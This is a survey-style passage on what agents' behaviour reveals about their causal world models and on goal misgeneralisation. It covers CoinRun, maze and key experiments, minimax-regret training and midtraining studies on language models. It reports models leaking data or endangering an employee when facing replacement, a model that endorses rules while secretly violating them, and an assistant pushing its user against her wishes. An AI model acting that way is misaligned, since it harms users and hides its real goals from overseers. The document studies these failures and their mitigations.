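An agent's behaviour can also fail to reveal what it believes about harm and fairness. In the training hospital, each treatment cures one in three of the patients with poor blood pressure. An agent might believe that both treatments cure the same patients, so that choosing treatment 1 deprives nobody of a cure. Or it might believe, as both models above imply, that they cure different patients, so that under treatment 1, 20% of all patients miss a recovery they would have had under treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show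 that behaviour places some limits on what an agent might believe about such harm. But any behaviour is compatible with an agent believing, or not believing, that its decisions are perfectly fair, in the sense that it would have achieved the same result for someone of a different sex or race.

### What competence under many shifts requires

In the medical example, an agent with the wrong causal model does worse as soon as someone changes blood pressure. So an agent that keeps doing well through many such changes can't be wrong about very much, even though the example seems to allow almost any causal beliefs. Richens and Everitt, two of the three researchers behind that example, turned this into a theorem.

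Richens and Everitt measure an agent's competence by its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. For example, if Model 1 is true, the agent with Model 2 has a regret of 0.6 under do(Z=1). Richens and Everitt first consider an agent with zero regret under every shift in a large set. They prove that one can use its choices alone to reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that influences its utility, including the probabilities and the direction of each causal link. This model includes links between variables that the agent never observes.

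The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuitive argument that an agent must know how the direct causes of its utility work to keep that utility high when something disturbs them. The same applies to the causes of those causes, and so on up the causal chain.

An observer can work out exact probabilities from an agent's choices by mixing two shifts and finding the point at which the choice changes. The mixing is needed because a single choice shows only which option the agent thinks is better. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), work through a small case. An agent guesses the value of a variable A, which is 0 or 1, and gets utility 1 for a correct guess. Another variable, B, might influence A. In fact, A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B = 0 and with probability 0.1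 when B = 1, but the observer doesn't know either probability.

The agent guesses 0 under do(B=0) and 1 under do(A=1). Suppose the observer tells the agent that do(B=0) will happen with probability q, and do(A=1) otherwise. A is then 0 with probability 0.7q. The agent's best guess changes when this probability equals 0.5, at q = 5/7. An observer who finds the change at 5/7 can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to recover 0.7, the probability that A is 0 under do(B=0).

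Repeating the procedure with do(B=1) and do(A=0) gives a change at q = 5/9. From this, the observer can work out that A is 1 with probability 0.9 when B = 1. The two settings of B lead to different probabilities for A, so B must influence A. The full proof applies this method to one variable after another, starting with those next to the utility and working outwards.

Real agents have some regret, and Richens and Everitt prove that the model reconstructed from such an agent is approximately right, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small. Weak causal links may be impossible to detect, because an agent can ignore them with little added regret. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find a policy with low regret.

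### The assumptions behind the theorem

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment that matters to its utility, and under random mixtures of those interventions. In the hospital, this would include changes in the mix of patient types, which nobody can observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer of these shifts has still learned some causal knowledge, but less.

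The theorem assumes the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because even this easier task requires a causal model. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. She can't experiment on the patients to relearn the job, so to assess their risks well from the first day, she has to know how the drug affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

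The theorem also requires that the right decision depends on the environment. If treatment 1 cured everyone under all conditions, an agent could always choose it without knowing anything else. The theorem has rare exceptions, in which a variable affects the spread of outcomes but not their average. Such a variable never changes which decision has the highest expected utility, so its effect can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

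Another assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This holds for a doctor who only assesses risk, but not for one who treats patients, because treatment changes their health. The medical example therefore has to be reformulated to satisfy the assumption. One can treat "would recover on treatment 0" and "would recover on treatment 1" as two facts about each patient that are settled before the agent chooses, so that the choice only determines which of them the utility depends on.

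Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its utility is higher when the grass is wet but lower when it uses the sprinkler. Its decision affects the grass, which in turn affects its utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that even in such cases, an agent that adapts to shifts must have learned the causal model. They extend the result to environments with several agents and to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the situation.

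In the original version of the guessing example, for instance, the agent's guess also influences B. But in each test the observer fixes the value of either B or A, so the guess cannot affect A and the same calculation still works. The method still requires prior knowledge. In the workshop version, the observer must already know the causal links immediately around the decision and the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects.

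None of these theorems guarantees that training will produce a causal model. As Richens and Everitt note, an agent can't learn a model that its training data do not identify. In the hospital, Model 1 and Model 2 fit the data equally well, so an agent trained only there could end up with either, and would be robust only by luck. The theorem implies that a robust agent must have got its causal knowledge from somewhere, such as more varied training or built-in assumptions. It gives no reason to think that an agent is robust if nobody has tested its robustness.

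### What competence at many goals requires

Developers often give an AI system many tasks in one environment instead of one task in many environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent needs to do this well. The agent receives a goal made up of a sequence of steps, such as "go to the workshop, then fetch the tool, then repair the machine". It can see the whole state of the environment, whose rules never change. The depth n of a goal is its number of steps, and the failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would on every goal up to the given depth.

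They prove that such an agent's policy contains an approximate model of what each action does. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the probability recovered from the policy, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 100 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,000. Long goals matter more than a low failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one on goals of depth 10,000 must still have a model accurate to about 0.022.

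The proof again relies on choices between two options. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to follow. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The observer gives it the goal of opening the door either exactly r times in ten tries or exactly r + 1 times. A competent robot aims for whichever is more likely. Seven openings are more likely than six or eight, so the robot aims for seven both when r = 6 and when r = 7. Its preference therefore switches from r + 1 to r at r = 7, and from this the observer estimates the door's probability of opening as 7.5/11, or about 0.68.

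An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. The agent has to know which action is best, but that action may succeed almost always or almost never.

The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen. The recovered models were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging for the theory, although the environment was far simpler than a real setting such as a hospital.

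The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it saw only part of its environment.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals in the same environment. Suppose two features of a state, X and Y, always change together. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows which combinations of X and Y each action produces, even if it doesn't know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. But if someone then sets X directly, the agent won't know whether Y will change too. A system that has succeeded at thousands of different tasks in the training hospital may therefore still have the wrong model of what happens when everyone takes the second drug.

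### Models that are accurate only in parts

The theorem about goals assumes that an agent stays within the same failure rate on every goal up to a given depth. Lu and colleagues argue that no realistic agent can do this once goals are deep enough. They prove that any suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at a certain step may succeed less than 1% as often as an ideal agent on a goal that requires that step 500 times.

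So they look at one transition at a time and construct goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability, like the goals about the sticky door. If the agent does well on those goals, the transition is certified, and the agent's implied probability for it must be close to the truth. For an agent with a low failure rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the earlier theorem. In their grid-world experiments at depth 100, this reduced the error bound from about 5.31% to 0.67%.

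Lu and colleagues produced such a partly accurate model by training an agent on a limited number of random moves in a maze with 625 states. They then used the agent's behaviour to certify which transitions it had learned. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. But it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent planned with an explicit model built from its own experience, so the experiment doesn't show whether neural networks also learn models that are accurate only in parts.

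We can infer much less about an agent's model from its behaviour when the agent fails than when it succeeds. Lu and colleagues prove that for any agent that does badly on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. The false model must get at least one transition probability wrong, but for long goals the guaranteed error can be small. For example, suppose an agent succeeds less than half the time on ten-step goals that an ideal agent always achieves. In some false model, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could, and the theorem guarantees only that some transition probability in that model is off by more than about 0.02.

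An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether a mistake came from the agent's planning or its model. Telling these apart requires comparing the agent with the real environment. The certification procedure does this using the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. It therefore works only in environments that somebody already understands, and a distribution shift may take the agent outside them.

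### Why competence does not settle goals

These results suggest that differences in causal belief tend to disappear as agents become competent under a wider range of shifts. If one treatment is much better for patients on the second drug, two agents that both achieve low regret under do(Z=1) must agree on which one it is. If they also share a utility function and do well under a wide enough range of shifts, their causal models must nearly agree about everything relevant to that utility.

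However, these results require someone to specify what counts as success. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known. Richens et al. and Lu et al. both give the agent a goal and assume that it tries to achieve it. An observer who assumes the wrong goal will also infer the wrong beliefs. In the guessing example, suppose the agent values a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0. Its choice then changes at q = 20/21 instead of 5/7. An observer who assumes equal values would infer that the agent believes A is 0 with probability 0.525 when B = 0, although the agent knows that the probability is 0.7.

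In this simple case, the observer could catch the error by setting A directly. If the observer sets A to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise, an agent with equal values changes its guess at p = 1/2, while this agent changes at p = 2/3. The test works because the agent can't be mistaken about how A is determined. Outside the laboratory, people can rarely set exactly the outcomes that an agent cares about, or even list them.

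Even if we discovered an agent's goal, the theorem would not guarantee that the agent understands variables that don't affect that goal. The clarity-seeking robot values only clear water, and in the kitchen only sediment affects clarity. It could have zero regret by its own utility function under every possible shift, and the theorem would then guarantee that it understands sediment and clarity, but not that it knows anything about lead.

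If developers could instead confirm that the robot had low regret by its owner's utility function under all the same shifts, they would have little left to worry about. The robot would have to leave a leaded glass at the tap whenever bringing it would do serious harm. But confirming this would require testing the robot with lead in the water and under every other change that matters to the owner. In the original kitchen, the clarity-seeking robot and a robot that wants safe water both score perfectly. Giving the clarity-seeking robot a complete and correct causal model would not distinguish them there either, because Richens and Everitt's converse result holds for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. The robot could use the same model to find the best policy for safe water or for clear water.

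## Goals that coincide in training and separate later

The clarity-seeking robot understands the kitchen but still brings poisoned water. Correct training could have given it that goal. Its owner scored every glass by safety, but the pipes contained no lead during training, so a glass was safe exactly when it was clear. Scoring the glasses by clarity instead would not have changed any score. Training changes the robot only through these scores, so whether it learns the safety rule or the clarity rule depends on something else, such as which is simpler.

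Clear water is a proxy goal here. Pursuing it leads to nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but not everywhere. This problem, goal misgeneralisation, differs from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is wrong. If the owner had rewarded clear water, the robot would be rewarded for the leaded glass. In goal misgeneralisation, the robot would lose reward for that glass, but no such glass came up in training.

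Shah and colleagues give an example in which Alice wants an assistant to book her flights. She scores a flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant sees costs, stops and times correctly, but it has to learn the three weights from two of Alice's past choices. It happens to settle on 1 for cost, −5 for a stop and 2 for flying at night.

| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
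|---|---|---|---|
| First | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| First | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |
| Second | One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice took, because each time she took the only non-stop one. Now suppose Alice has two non-stop flights to choose from, a day flight at cost 4 and a night flight at cost 8. She prefers the day flight, which her weights score at −4, to the night flight, which they score at −11. The assistant books the night flight because its weights score that flight at 10 and the day flight at 4. It has learned that Alice likes expensive flights at night, and nothing in her past choices contradicts this.

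Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure in a trained agent. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that survive the shift, since otherwise it will fail for lack of skill. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Nearly every practical task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

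### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents dodged obstacles as well as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs.

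An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. All three experiments suggest that the coin had little or no influence on the agent.

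When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and more randomisation reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two trained parts. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent had been rewarded for getting the coin, but the actor behaved as if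 the goal was to move right, and the critic as if it was to reach the wall.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in a maze where a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese. In training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. When they instead trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, it relied on location until that region was quite large. The mouse needed more variety in training than the CoinRun agent did, so the 2% figure is not a general rule.

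In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the mouse could not use location as a proxy. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the mouse went for the gem 89% of the time. It had generalised by colour rather than shape. The reward in training was always both yellow and a line, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers meant by "yellow line".

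The third environment had keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth collecting every key. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Keys were only a means to the reward, but the agent came across them more often than it opened chests, which may have made them easier to learn as a goal.

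### Shifts that the agent causes

The researchers changed the environment in these experiments, but an agent can also change it by succeeding. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields was usually right. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the game after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

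The short games contained some evidence against the wrong goal, because the agent sometimes earned reward for eating an apple but never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those games.

Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. It never stopped learning, so it had no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and none grew back.

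### Cases outside games

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after prompting the user for their values. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still output a question ("What's 6?") before the answer, as the computer had in every example.

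Image classifiers behave similarly. Shah and colleagues cite one that was trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Calling these goals is a stretch, since a classifier doesn't plan, but they fit the same definition.

An example from a deployed product is less certain. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have approved of the advice. In that case, the model had correctly learned from feedback that was wrong.

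Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met them in restaurants, so it learned to arrange meetings in restaurants instead of wherever she prefers. When the pandemic starts, the assistant knows that Alice wants a video call, but it tries to talk her into going out. Better information about her wishes would only help it persuade her. Training always leaves many features of the world fixed like this, and developers can't vary all of them.

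Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure, so the results show that it can happen but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, not how often it does in practice.

### How average reward hides a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible layout of the environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level does not penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the optimum on the true goal.

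A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for a mouse whose proxy goal is to reach the corner. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, the mouse will get it anyway.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β afterwards. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare policies by their regret on each level, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

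Suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses the entire reward of 1 on each of them. Its average loss is 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01, but its worst-case regret is 1.

Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximise average reward. In practice it never finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it finds some policy within ε of it. If ε is 0.02, a policy that pursues the proxy qualifies, because its average loss in training is only 0.01. A policy that pursues the true goal but wastes a little time on every level can also qualify. Training could therefore produce either. If the two goals require different behaviour on 95% of levels after the shift, the proxy policy's average loss rises to 0.95.

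Their first theorem generalises this. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the training optimum pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and loses more than βC. The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α.

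The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, an objective called minimax expected regret. The policy is trained to do as well as possible against an imaginary adversary that picks the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective has regret of at most ε after any shift among the same levels. This holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have zero regret on all of them. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets later. The proxy policy in the example has a worst-case regret of 1, which rules it out for any ε below 1.

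The adversary has to maximise regret, not just minimise reward. Otherwise it could choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so training on them would teach the mouse nothing. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The first theorem shows that training on the average can end with the wrong goal, but not that it will, because it leaves out which goals are easier for an agent to learn. The second theorem assumes that developers can train in the levels that separate the goals once they have found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Both assumptions might fail in the kitchen. The owner may have no way to put lead in the training water, and if she judges glasses by their appearance, she will reward the wrong ones.

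### Searching for the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid-worlds modelled on the earlier experiments. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner of a maze, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in training, and 10 keys and 3 chests afterwards. They varied the share of levels that separate the goals, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%.

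The standard method, training on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix, produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless enough of the levels required different behavior for the intended goal and the proxy goal. The required share was about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and at the proxy goal.

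Two other methods approximate the adversary. The first keeps a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them repeatedly. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. Both methods usually selected the levels that separate the two goals far more often than chance would. In the corner maze, agents trained with either method learned the right goal when only 1% of levels separated the two goals, and some versions needed even fewer.

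These methods fell short of the theorem in two ways. An adversary that draws from the training mix can't replay a level it has never drawn, so every method became less reliable as separating levels became rarer. The edits in the main experiments also never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did, ACCEL could prevent the failure even though the original mix contained no separating levels.

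The other difficulty is measuring regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate instead uses the best score the agent has ever achieved on a level. Suppose the best possible score is 3 but the agent has never got more than 1. If it gets 1 again, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary then drops the level that the agent most needs. Something like this seems to have happened with keys and chests, where an agent rarely does well by luck when chests are scarce. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary random training. With the exact best possible score, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every tested share above zero. But computing that score requires a program that can solve each maze, and nobody has an equivalent program for most real tasks.

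### Asking a mentor

If developers can't find the cases where the goals separate in advance, an agent might recognise them when they come up and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could, at any step, ask the mentor what to do.

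In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, which improved its score even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, although it had never seen one there in training.

Trinh and colleagues then used a separate program to detect unusual situations, from the image on the screen or from the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, especially with the internal representation. But asking just as often at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than asking when unsure. Random requests probably helped because many of them came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

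Two controllers were trained directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, as a test of how much better an agent could do. Both scored far higher than all the other methods. The controller that received the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, so that the mentor would guide the landing.

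Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a controller might ignore information about the coin if ledges were a good enough guide. If they are right, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation resembles the robot without the concept of safety more than the clarity-seeking robot, because an agent that cannot tell coins from background cannot notice that a coin is in the wrong place. The agent in the keys and chests environment is a clearer case of a misplaced goal, because it must recognise chests to open them.

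### Keeping several goals open

Shah and colleagues suggest another approach, in which an agent keeps every goal that fits its training and defers to a person whenever those goals conflict. They also note that an agent that waits for all its candidate goals to agree may rarely act, and that the behavior of one that averages them depends heavily on each goal's initial weight.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this in CoinRun. They first trained their agent with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right and recording what it saw, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

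A "prudent" agent then maximised the average of the two candidate reward functions. Another agent showed a person two images, one for each function, and the person picked the one that showed success. This choice was the only human feedback the agent received. It then practised in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
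| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The choice changed the agent's behaviour. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the agent with the right reward function turned back. But the second agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from poor play. The algorithm is also a proprietary product of Aligned AI, the lead author's company. The paper describes this as a solution to the CoinRun problem and expresses hope that the method will extend to others, but it tests only the one game.

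Averaging works well in CoinRun because an agent can usually get the coin and then reach the end. In the kitchen, the candidate goals conflict. Suppose a robot knows about lead but isn't sure whether its owner wants clear water or safe water, and gives each goal a weight of one half. The average utility of bringing a glass of clear water that contains lead is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−10) = −4.5, so the robot leaves the glass. If the weight on clear water were above 10/11, the robot would bring the glass. Averaging therefore protects the owner only if the true goal is among the candidates and has enough weight. Averaging also requires the old concepts to still apply in the new environment, and they do not when there is what Armstrong and colleagues call model splintering.

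### Ambiguous training in language models

Recent experiments create the same ambiguity in language models on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things or for American things. Before this training, they had trained one copy on artificial documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

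Both models trained on the same conversations about cheese but generalised differently. The first came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second agreed more often with pro-American political positions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the conversations. The documents therefore influenced what the models learned from examples that fit both explanations.

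Li and colleagues used the same method in a more realistic test, where a model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can respond by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Training on documents about why a model should accept being replaced, and then on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with much more data, this second approach worked about as well as the first on one of the two models.

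Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be fragile. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews. Under the Charter, each run goes to a qualified crew, starting with those that have had the fewest runs that year, and there is no rule about price. The alternative, Coin, is to choose the cheapest crews. They trained one copy of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 assignments for which the two goals led to the same choice.

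When the goals later conflicted, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite goal, and repeated the training. The first copy now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit 46%.

In CoinRun, 2% of levels were enough to teach the agent the intended goal, and here 2% of examples were enough to remove it. In both cases, most of the training data were compatible with either goal, so the few examples that distinguished the two goals had a large effect. This is consistent with the theorem about average reward, under which training may ignore rare examples but doesn't have to. Developers therefore can't count on rare mistakes in the training data being harmless.

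The model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the Charter about as readily as the one that had not, so asking it about its goal would not have revealed the change. In a version that used reinforcement learning and let the model reason in writing, it often discussed the Charter's rules and sometimes quoted them before choosing the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it forgot some of the rules or ignored them. If it ignored them, it resembles the clarity-seeking robot.

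They also tested whether a model applies rules it has read about but never practised. The practice examples used only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model, but only from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues caution that they used few families of models, trained most versions only once, and may not have used the best methods. AI companies may have better unpublished ones.

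It would help to predict how a model will generalise before training it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tests this on 66 values from developers' guidelines, by training models to follow one value and measuring how their behaviour changes on the others. A model's internal activity while it applies two values predicts these changes much better than the wording of the values does, so two values that sound alike may not generalise together.

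### Whether there is a wrong goal

The term "goal misgeneralisation" suggests that the agent has a goal and that this goal can be compared with the right one. One objection is that a reward function and a goal are different kinds of object. The reward function in CoinRun assigns a number to each situation and action in the game. An agent's goal, if it has one, ranks the outcomes in its own world-model, which may include much more than the game. For example, an agent that knew about the computer running CoinRun might care about coins, or about the number in memory that records its reward. Because the reward function covers only events in the game, it doesn't determine which of these goals is correct.

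Extending a reward function to new situations also requires a choice. The designers of the gem maze rewarded the agent for reaching yellow lines and never decided whether it should prefer a yellow gem or a red line. "Misgeneralisation" implies that there was a correct way to generalise, but in this case there wasn't one, because nobody had an intention that covered the new situation. Where such an intention exists, an agent can misgeneralise even if the reward function never stated it, just as people call software faulty when it does something other than what its programmer meant. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and in the flight assistant example, Alice has preferences about price and time.

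Another complaint is that the term combines two problems. An agent might have a single goal that is slightly off, such as a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Or it might have many separate drives that happened to balance in training. Evolution, for example, gave humans many drives rather than the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, so people who use contraception have not misunderstood that goal. A slightly wrong concept needs correcting, but an agent with many drives would first have to be made to care about one thing. The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic favoured different outcomes, may be closer to the second case.

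The behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use avoids these disputes. Researchers can apply it to a game agent, a language model or a program that fits three weights without inspecting the system's internal workings. It does, however, require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues tried their own behavioural test in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing some goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised its route.

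However, many goals fit the same behaviour. "Move right" and "reach the wall" both described the CoinRun agent until someone made the wall permeable. Shah and colleagues define a system's goals relative to a setting, so the goal that fits its behaviour after one shift may not predict what it does after the next. Their definition also treats the mistaken robot and the clarity-seeking robot alike. Ngo and colleagues instead define goals as internal representations, either an explicit model of reward or something that plays the same role. To use that definition, researchers have to find those representations inside a network.

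Even the behavioural definition depends partly on what the system has learned internally. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little extra training. If the CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin, it might need a lot of retraining to learn one, and running past the coin would then count as a failure of capability.

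## Human values stated in concepts the AI may not share

Designers can easily check whether an agent has reached a coin, because they can see the coin and the game records the contact. Much of what people care about is harder to check. The kitchen robot's owner wants safe water but can see only whether it is clear. She may also want strangers on another continent to be happy, although she will never meet them.

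### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, treats a person as an agent that maximises expected utility and argues that this utility depends mostly on latent variables in the person's own world-model. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. They care about how these things really are, not only about their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even if they never learn whether this is true. In a later comment on the post, Wentworth imagines a customer who pays to have her name engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If someone removes the plaque at the last minute, she doesn't get what she wanted, even though she never finds out.

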